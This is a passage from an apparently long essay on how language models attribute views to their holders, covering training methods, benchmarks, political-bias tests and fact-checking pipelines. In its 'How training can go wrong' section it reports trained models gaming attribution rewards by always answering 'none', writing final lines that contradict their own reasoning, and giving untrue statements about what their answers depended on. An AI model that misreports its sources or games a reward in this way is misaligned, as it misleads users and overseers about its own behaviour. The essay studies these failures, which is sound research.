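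A simple rule can achieve part of this gain. Attributing the answer to the user whenever it matches the user's suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model that gives a wrong answer the user suggested has usually taken it from the user. The harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, so this rule can score no higher than 0.50. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on this test, so it had learned more than to check whether the answer matched the suggestion.

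The skill transferred only partly to kinds of information absent from the training examples. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer came in a data field attached to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. With differently worded prompts, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Notes in the system prompt showed almost no gain. Training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting search results (0.53, down from 0.72), because it had learned to credit either the user or nobody. A developer teaching a model to attribute opinions should therefore vary both whose opinions the examples contain and how they are worded.

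A removal test is slow because it needs four extra answers for each piece of information. Reading a claim's source from the model's internal state would be quicker, but *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that this doesn't work once a passage is in the prompt. Claims the model remembered and claims it took from the passage looked alike. The difference showed only when the researchers removed the passage. Depending on the model, it still produced the claim in 33% to 84% of the remembered cases, compared with 10% to 60% of the cases where the claim came from the passage.

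Knowing what influenced an answer is different from knowing who holds a view. A landlords' leaflet might lead a model to write "Landlords say that caps shrink supply", which attributes the view to the landlords, or "I'd vote against the cap", which presents the view as the model's own. The leaflet is the influence in both cases. A model could also write "Caps shrink supply", credit the leaflet on the last line, and pass the removal test while stating the landlords' opinion as fact. Disclosing the influence would still have helped Grok's users, who could have learned from the answer itself that it relied on Musk's posts.

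### Rewarding correct attribution

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. To teach attribution, the answers in a pair could differ by a few words, such as "Landlords say that caps shrink supply" and "Caps shrink supply". The developer would also need pairs in which the plain sentence is better, because otherwise the model could learn to attribute everything.

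The reward for correct attribution can be very simple. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a small model has up to five actions to find the paper that a passage of scientific text cites. It makes eight attempts at each passage and is rewarded only if it names the paper the original author cited. Rewarding correct attribution of opinions would require a similar record of who said what, as well as a check that the answer doesn't state the opinion as fact.

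After fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that was a weighted sum of two scores, one for how closely the text matched a reference answer and one for how accurate the tags were. They also trained versions with only one score.

| Training | Text overlap with the reference (0–100) | Tag accuracy (0–100) | Overall grade from an AI judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8 | 50.5 | 2.62 |
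| Plus both rewards | 42.2 | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| Plus text reward only | 11.9 | 24.7 | 2.20 |
| Plus tag reward only | 24.6 | 60.3 | 2.71 |

Rewarding only the tags gave the most accurate tags but much worse text. Rewarding only the text made both worse, possibly because the text score averages over the sentences the model writes, so the model can score well by writing a few safe ones. Most of the improvement in the tags came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with both rewards added less than a point, although it raised the judge's grade.

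Zhou and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which barely changed the model. The model earned a reward whenever its last line agreed with a removal test. But about 79% of its answers during training didn't depend on the suggestion, so it could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". It could also make "none" correct by ignoring the suggestion. Balanced accuracy ended at 0.51. The researchers had left out parts of an earlier method, including a step that balances the two kinds of case, so this result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. A developer rewarding attribution would face the same problem if most training sentences needed no attribution.

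### Labelling the sources of training text

The most demanding method changes pretraining itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document had its web address at the top for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used plain documents so that the model would also work without addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference to training speed. However, in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

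Those models read source labels but don't learn to produce them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to name the document from which it had learned a fact. They wrote 100,000 documents about invented people and gave each one an identifier. They then trained the model to answer questions and cite identifiers for half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

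When the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the right document in the test. When it followed every sentence, the model's first guess was right for 47% of the questions it had answered correctly, but the repetition made the training text about 80% longer. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

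Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each of five datasets a tag instead of tagging each document. Their models learned to add the dataset's tag after an answer only when the prompt contained a special marker. The tag was right about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for a separate small model that read the finished answers. But the datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and weapons, so telling them apart is easier than telling landlords' views on rent caps from economists' views.

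Labeling a training document with its web address doesn't identify everyone whose views appear in it. A report on SVT's website may quote a critic of Viktor Orbán, and a model trained with only that label could attribute the critic's view to SVT. To prevent that, individual sentences would need labels naming the people they quote.

### Stance tagging

Stance tagging would label each sentence with who holds the view and the model's attitude to it. Four attitudes are enough for most sentences. The model can endorse the view, reject it, leave it open, or perform it because the user asked. The table shows an invented answer that was tagged by hand.

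| Sentence | Holder | Model's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenants' unions say that a cap would keep families in their homes." | Tenants' unions | Leaves open |
| "Schools would lose fewer pupils." | Tenants' unions | Leaves open |
| "As the housing office has shown, a third of tenants moved last year." | Housing office | Endorses |
| "The landlords' association wrongly claims that rents had nothing to do with it." | Landlords' association | Rejects |
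| "I'd build more homes before capping rents." | The model | Endorses |
| "Here is the slogan you asked for: Let our neighbours stay!" | The user's campaign | Performs |

A tag can't replace good wording. In the second sentence, the tag attributes the claim to the unions, but the text doesn't. A program could detect this mismatch and prompt the model to reword the sentence. A sentence such as "The unions want a cap, but it would fail" needs two tags, one for each clause.

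The model could produce the tag at any of three points:

- **Before the sentence.** The model chooses the holder and attitude first and can then word the sentence to fit them. But it may come to depend on the tags. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, identifiers at the start of documents made the model worse at answering questions without them. Finishing the training with untagged text might help.
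- **Within the sentence.** Markers open and close around the words that belong to each holder. This shows the attribution scope exactly, but it requires the most detailed labels.
- **After the sentence.** The model labels what it has just written. This is the easiest to add to existing answers, but the tag comes too late to improve the sentence it describes.

The identifier experiment also suggests tagging each sentence with the holder of its view rather than listing all the holders at the end, although naming a document is a different task from naming who holds an opinion.

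In training, the model would try to predict both the text and the tags, and the quantity to minimise would be a weighted sum:

*L* = *T* + *λG*.

*T* is the text loss, the sum of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. *G* is the tag loss, the same sum over the correct holders and attitudes. *λ* sets how much the tag loss counts. Mo and colleagues similarly added a weighted loss on answers with dataset tags to the loss on plain answers.

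The weight *λ* matters because a sentence contains many tokens but only one tag. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. The text loss is 10 × 1.61 = 16.1. If the model gives the correct holder a probability of 0.8 and the correct attitude 0.5, the tag loss is 0.22 + 0.69 ≈ 0.92. With *λ* = 1, the tag makes up only about 5% of the total loss, so training would mostly improve the text. With *λ* = 10, it makes up about 36%. Wei and colleagues' results with a single reward suggest that too high a weight would damage the text.

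People could supply the holder labels and check them against the sources. For the attitude labels, a developer could borrow the idea behind the removal test and use the model's own behaviour. If the model didn't keep to a claim when asked about it directly in different wordings, the developer would label the claim "leaves open" and rewrite any "I think" in the sentence.

### How training can go wrong

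A model can learn to write attributions without learning to make them accurate. If a grader rewards first-person phrases, the model can add "I think" to claims that it is no more likely to stand by than others. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a model trained on shuffled labels learned to write proper attribution lines but credited influential and non-influential suggestions equally often, so users couldn't use the lines to tell which suggestions were influential.

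Another risk is that the model attributes everything. If a grader penalises missing attributions but not needless ones, the model can avoid penalties by putting "experts say" before every fact. Even the model trained on removal-test labels often credited users for answers it could already give on its own. Annotators examined 50 of its false credits and found that 48 were of this kind. Each credit ended with the untrue statement "I would not have given this answer without it". Penalising both errors in the reward, and including examples that need no attribution, would make needless attribution less likely.

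Tags can also contradict other parts of the model's output. In one test question, a data field falsely listed Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. The trained Qwen3-8B answered "Fidel Castro", and its reasoning named the data field as the source, but its final line was "RELIED ON: none". When the reasoning included a draft of that line, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training.

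Stance tags could fail in the same way. The loss *L* rewards a model for predicting the tags in its training examples, whether or not those tags match its answers to direct questions. A model could tag "I'd build more homes before capping rents" as endorsed, then tell the next user who asks that it has no opinion on housing. Labels based on the model's own answers would reduce this risk at first, but further training can change those answers, so developers would have to question the model again and update the labels.

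## How can the marking be measured?

Existing tests each measure part of the marking. Some record how a model's wording changes when a user asks for its opinion, some check for political opinions presented as the model's own, and others compare the answers it gives to opposing political requests. None of the tests described here combines checking the views in an answer against the answer's sources with then asking the model whether it agrees with those views. A fuller test would include both steps, and would also involve asking readers whose views they thought the answer expressed.

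Attribution faithfulness is how accurately a text shows who holds each view and whether the model endorses it, judged against the text's sources and the model's own stable position. A tester can split this into four checks. In the invented examples below, a tenants' union has written that rent caps "may slow evictions", and each answer fails one check.

| Check | Question | Answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
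| Holder | Does the answer name the right person or group? | "Landlords say that caps may slow evictions." |
| Content and strength | Does it give the holder's claim, as firmly as the holder made it? | "The union says that caps stop evictions." |
| Label | Does it present a reported view as reported and an endorsed view as endorsed? | "Caps may slow evictions." |
| Direct questions | Does the model keep to the view when a user asks about it? | "I agree with the union", from a model that disagrees when the user rephrases the question |

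The content check needs more than a yes-or-no grade. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares each sentence that cites a source with that source and grades it on five levels. The intermediate levels are for claims that appear in the source but have lost a critical qualifier, changed direction or been placed in a misleading context. In the table, "stop" has replaced "may slow", and a lenient yes-or-no grader might accept the change because the union did write about evictions.

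### Calculating the error rates

Suppose a tester gives a model a set of articles about rent caps and asks it 50 questions. In the answers, annotators find 200 sentences that pass on a view from the articles. Of these, 30 state the view as plain fact and 170 name a holder. The holder is wrong in 17 of the 170 and right in the other 153. Of those 153, 23 change what the holder said or how firmly the holder said it.

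The annotators also find 80 sentences that state undisputed facts, and the model has put "experts say" before four of them.

Some of the questions were requests for advice, and the model made 40 recommendations in response. It gave 28 in its own voice and credited the other 12 only to "many experts" or a similar group. The tester then asked the model directly about each recommendation, in several wordings. The model stood by 21 of the 28 and 9 of the 12, so it endorsed 30 of the 40.

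| Error | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution loss | 30 of 200 views from the articles | 15% |
| Misattribution | 17 of 170 views with a named holder | 10% |
| Changed content or strength | 23 of 153 views with the right holder | 15% |
| Needless attribution | 4 of 80 undisputed facts | 5% |
| Disguised endorsement | 9 of 30 recommendations that the model endorses | 30% |
| Unstable endorsement | 7 of 28 recommendations in the model's own voice | 25% |

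Together, the three kinds of error in reporting views from the articles affect 70 of the 200 sentences, although each rate looks modest alone. Only 65% name the right holder and give the view accurately. But a single total wouldn't show what went wrong. The EBU's 6%, for example, combines lost and misassigned attributions, so a developer can't tell from it which error to work on.

The tester divides the 17 misattributions by the number of views with a named holder, and counts omitted holders as attribution loss. If the tester divided by all 200 views, a model could lower its misattribution rate by naming fewer holders.

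A model could reduce attribution loss to zero by attributing everything. Balanced accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues use, guards against this by weighting both error rates equally. A model with error rates of 15% for attribution loss and 5% for needless attribution scores 1 − (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.90. A model that attributed every sentence would score 0.50.

The three recommendations that the model credited to experts but didn't stand by are not disguised endorsements, but they may still be poor answers because the reader can't find out who the experts are.

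The rate of disguised endorsement is also imprecise because it is based on 30 recommendations. If the recommendations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 48%. For attribution loss, which is based on 200 views, it would be about 11% to 21%. The true uncertainty is larger because sentences from the same answer tend to share errors.

### Asking for a report and then for an opinion

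*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, a benchmark from July 2026, measures whether models switch between reporting and endorsing when a user asks them to. It has 104 items, ranging from value judgements such as "Freedom is more important than security" to textbook questions about enzymes. The textbook items are a control, because a model asked for its opinion about an enzyme shouldn't give one. The researchers gave eight models each item in five wordings, always in a new conversation, and asked for up to 150 words of plain prose.

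| Wording | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The model's "take" on the question |
| Expert | What "mainstream academic or expert opinion" generally holds |
| Own view | The model's "personal position", as an agent with its own views |
| Range | A map of "the range of existing opinions" |
| Challenge | Whether the model agrees with a user who finds the answer "fairly clear-cut" |

The simplest of the benchmark's measures is the attribution rate, which compares two kinds of phrases:

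attribution rate = *s* / (*s* + *t*).

The rate is *s*/(*s* + *t*), where *s* is the number of first-person phrases in the answer, such as "I think", and *t* is the number of phrases that refer to others, such as "experts argue". An answer with one "I think" and three phrases like "experts argue" has a rate of 1/4, or 0.25. An answer with neither kind of phrase has no rate and is left out.

A computer program counts the phrases from two fixed lists of 15. Neither list includes "Landlords say" or "I disagree", although one of the models, GLM-5, opened an answer with "I disagree". The rate therefore leaves out many cues that a reader would notice.

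The other main measure, stance content density, depends on what each sentence does. Two judge models, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, give every sentence one of three labels:

- A: the sentence states a fact, cites research or reports someone else's view.
- B: the sentence expresses the speaker's own stance, with or without a hedge.
- C: the sentence is filler, a transition or a disclaimer.

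If *a* and *b* are the numbers of sentences with labels A and B, then

stance content density = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

A sentence gets an A or a B only if both judges choose that label. If they disagree, it gets a C and is left out of the calculation. Suppose an answer has eight sentences, and the judges agree on three A's and two B's but disagree about the other three. The density is 2/5, or 0.40. If both judges had labeled those three sentences B, it would have been 5/8, or about 0.63.

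This rule keeps doubtful labels out of the score, but it may also exclude the sentences that confuse readers most. If one judge read "Caps are a blunt instrument" as the model's stance and the other read it as part of what economists say, the benchmark would ignore the sentence. The researchers did not record how often the judges disagreed, so the number of excluded sentences is unknown.

The measure of the switch from reporting to endorsing is each model's score with the own-view wording minus its score with the expert wording, averaged over the items. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's overall stance on an item agreed across the neutral, own-view and challenge wordings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

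| Model | Shift in attribution rate | Shift in stance density | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.982 | 0.539 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.975 | 0.523 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5 | 0.910 | 0.393 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.571 | 0.382 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.438 | 0.225 | 0.26 |
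| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.471 | 0.091 | 0.22 |

All eight models took more stances when the user asked for their own view, but the shift in density ranged from 0.091 to 0.552. Stances were rare with the expert wording, so a small shift mostly means that a model rarely took a stance even when asked for its own view. Capability doesn't explain the differences. Gemma, the smallest model, had the largest shift, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller shift than the lightweight Gemini model.

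A larger shift isn't always better. Someone who asks a medical chatbot about drug interactions needs the evidence, and a chatbot that readily offers personal opinions could do harm.

The most important result for attribution is that, under the neutral wording, most models used almost no first-person phrases but still had a stance density between 0.27 and 0.48. This means that between about a quarter and a half of the sentences labelled A or B expressed the model's own stance, nearly always without an "I think". A test that only searched for such phrases would have missed these stances. The user had asked for the model's "take", so the question showed whose view the answer gave, but someone who reads the same paragraph in a forwarded email, without the question, doesn't have that clue.

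The low agreement across wordings is a reason to doubt that one answer shows a model's stable position. It doesn't mean that the models kept reversing themselves, because moving from a neutral answer to a favourable one also lowers the figure. The user in the challenge wording also never says which answer is clear-cut. GLM-5 disagreed that the issue was clear-cut at all, and a judge could have recorded that as opposition to the claim under discussion.

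The benchmark can't detect attribution loss because label A covers both stated facts and reported views. The attribution rate doesn't detect it either, since its lists don't include phrases like "Landlords say". Even with separate labels for facts and reports, the judges would need the source documents to catch the error.

The accuracy of the judges' labels is also unknown, because the researchers had no human-labelled sentences to compare them with. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much its answers to the same prompt would vary.

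### Tests of political answers

OpenAI's political bias test, published in October 2025, checks whether a model presents opinions as its own. It contains about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The grader penalised answers that expressed personal political opinions, gave one-sided coverage, dismissed the user's viewpoint, amplified the user's political language, or refused to engage without a good reason. Scare quotes around the user's words could count as dismissing the viewpoint.

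Among the older models, o3 had a worst-case bias score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Presenting opinions as the model's own was one of the three most common problems. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias. The rubric was strict enough that even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero.

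The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. The comparison is rough, because one company counted responses and the other counted US conversations.

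In this test, a grader reading "Critics say that caps fail" can see that the model has credited the opinion to someone else, but even a better grader couldn't tell from the sentence whether the critics said so, or whether the model would say the same if asked directly. The test also excluded answers that used web search, where the model has to keep track of what its sources said.

Anthropic's test compares answers to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of rent caps and the other for an essay against them. A grader model then decides whether the two answers are equally helpful. It also records refusals and mentions of opposing perspectives.

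The result depends on what the grader counts as even treatment. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer contained only a statement that the issue was complex and people disagreed, or when one side got a deeper, clearer argument with more evidence. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4.

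A model can treat both sides equally and still leave out every attribution. For example, it might state "Caps shrink supply" as fact in one essay and "Caps protect tenants" as fact in the other. Whether the missing attribution is a problem depends on what the user asked for. Plain assertions are expected in a campaign speech, where the model is performing a role, but in two summaries of what each side thinks, they would hide whose views the reader is getting.

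Most results for models released in 2026 concern even treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scores of 99% for even-handedness. The website could not find out how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic used.

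The site also ran 36 pairs of its own through Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A judge model from another company rated each Claude model even-handed on at least 34 of them. That is consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, since a model that is even-handed only 90% of the time would still pass 34 or more pairs about 29% of the time. In repeated tests, the site found stronger signs of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from the one Claude pair it retested.

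Researchers ran a larger study before Sweden's 2026 election, described in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). They gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and classed the just over 148,000 resulting texts as positive, negative or neutral towards each proposal. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok differed clearly from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

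The tasks ranged from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts, so a positive text could contain the model's own verdict, a report of what supporters think, or a view expressed at the user's request. The three classes record which way a text leans, so a tester would need another label for whose view it is.

### When splitting a text removes "said"

Many automatic fact-checkers split an answer into short claims and check each one separately. This makes it easier to find the error in a long sentence, but it can also remove the words that attribute a claim to someone. For example, a program might split "Ruiz said that caps shrink supply and push up rents" into two claims, "Caps shrink supply" and "Caps push up rents".

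The fact-checker would then look for evidence that caps push up rents instead of evidence that Ruiz said so. If caps don't push up rents, it would mark an accurate report of Ruiz's view as an error. If they do, it would accept the claim even if Ruiz had never mentioned rents. An answer that left Ruiz out would produce the same two claims, so the program couldn't detect the missing attribution.

In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) tested the splitting instructions from FActScore, an earlier method for checking facts in long texts, and found that splitting a text into claims could weaken or remove attribution. One original sentence reported what some people "said they thought", but the resulting claim simply stated the belief. Another described a Facebook post that dated 11 photos to the 1918 flu pandemic, and the resulting claims gave less indication that the date came from the post.

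CREDENCE instructs the model that splits text into claims to keep the reporting verb and never to turn reported intentions into events. It then checks whether the claims preserve this wording, using a list of 27 verb forms such as "said", "claimed" and "denied". The scores were 0.95 to 0.97 with the list, and 0.98 to 0.99 with a language model that compares the meaning of the texts.

These high scores cover only part of the problem. The list includes "said" and "saying" but not "say" or "says", and "argued" but not "argue". A search for the exact forms would miss "many economists say" and "critics argue", as well as "according to" and "thought". Tran and colleagues plan to add more forms of the verbs.

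The list also mixes neutral verbs with ones that can commit the writer to the claim, such as "revealed" and "admitted". If a program replaced "Ruiz claimed that caps fail" with "Ruiz revealed that caps fail", a check for any verb on the list would still find one, although the new sentence presents the claim as true. To catch the change, a tester would have to compare what the two verbs imply about whether the writer accepts the claim.

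CREDENCE repairs claims that combine several statements, lose a name or number, or repeat each other, but it doesn't use the reporting-verb check to decide which claims to repair. A name or number counts as kept if it appears anywhere in the set of claims. "Ruiz made a statement" and "Caps fail" could therefore pass together, even though neither connects Ruiz with the view.

To keep the connection, "Ruiz said" has to be repeated in every claim that reports his view. Tran and colleagues describe a similar problem with the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." When a program splits it into two claims, the time stays with the crash, and a fact-checker who sees only the other claim doesn't know when the website went offline.

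Splitting with CREDENCE made verdicts 1 to 22 percentage points more accurate than splitting with the FActScore instructions on five collections of fact-checking problems. The two methods differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reporting verbs.

### A test with sources, questions and readers

A test of attribution faithfulness could combine what these methods measure separately. The following design uses rent caps as its example, and nobody appears to have run it.

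1. Choose documents that make clear who holds each view, and add some undisputed facts. Two people independently list every view with its holder and how firmly the holder states it, then settle their differences.
2. Give the model the documents and ask for a summary, a recommendation and a campaign speech.
3. Split each answer into records that keep the holder, the claim and the model's commitment together. "Ruiz said that caps fail" becomes "Ruiz; caps fail; reported". Compare the records with the list from step 1.
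4. In new conversations with the same documents, ask the model about each claim that it endorsed or credited to an unnamed group. Use several wordings, including one from a user who takes the opposite side.
5. Show the answers to readers who haven't seen the documents. Ask them who holds each view and whether the model agrees with it.

The documents stay in the prompt in step 4 because they may contain good reasons for the model's recommendation. Repeating the questions without the documents, as in the removal test, would show whether the model's view depended on them.

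A model could do most of the labelling in step 3, but people should first label a sample that includes plenty of reports, plain facts and unmarked stances. A model that agrees with them about facts and reports but not about unmarked stances could have high average accuracy and still get the hardest cases wrong. The tester should keep disputed sentences as a separate category instead of dropping them, since disagreement among careful annotators suggests that ordinary readers may be confused too.

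Asking readers what they think the model believes can reveal problems that checking a summary against its sources would miss. Suppose a summary correctly reports that landlords oppose rent caps, and 40% of readers conclude that the model opposes them. Annotators would find no error in the summary, but the developer might still want to change its wording or layout. To test whether readers answer differently when a paragraph is copied out of its conversation, the tester could show some readers the whole conversation and others only the paragraph.

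These readers may be right about the model by accident. If the model also opposes caps whenever a user asks it directly, their conclusion matches its stable position, even though the summary gave them no good reason to reach it. The tester should therefore record separately what the text signals, what readers conclude and what the model answers, because a single combined score would treat a correct guess as evidence of clear writing.

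To estimate a loss rate of about 15% to within 3 percentage points, a tester would need roughly 540 reported views, or more if many came from the same answers. Testing several models on a single set of documents about housing would not show whether the results apply to other subjects.

Anthropic's pairing could show whether a model marks some people's views more carefully than others'. The tester would prepare two versions of each document with the holders swapped, so that a claim comes from landlords in one and from tenants' unions in the other. If the model dropped the holder from 20% of the claims when they came from landlords and 10% when they came from unions, it would be stating landlords' opinions as fact twice as often.
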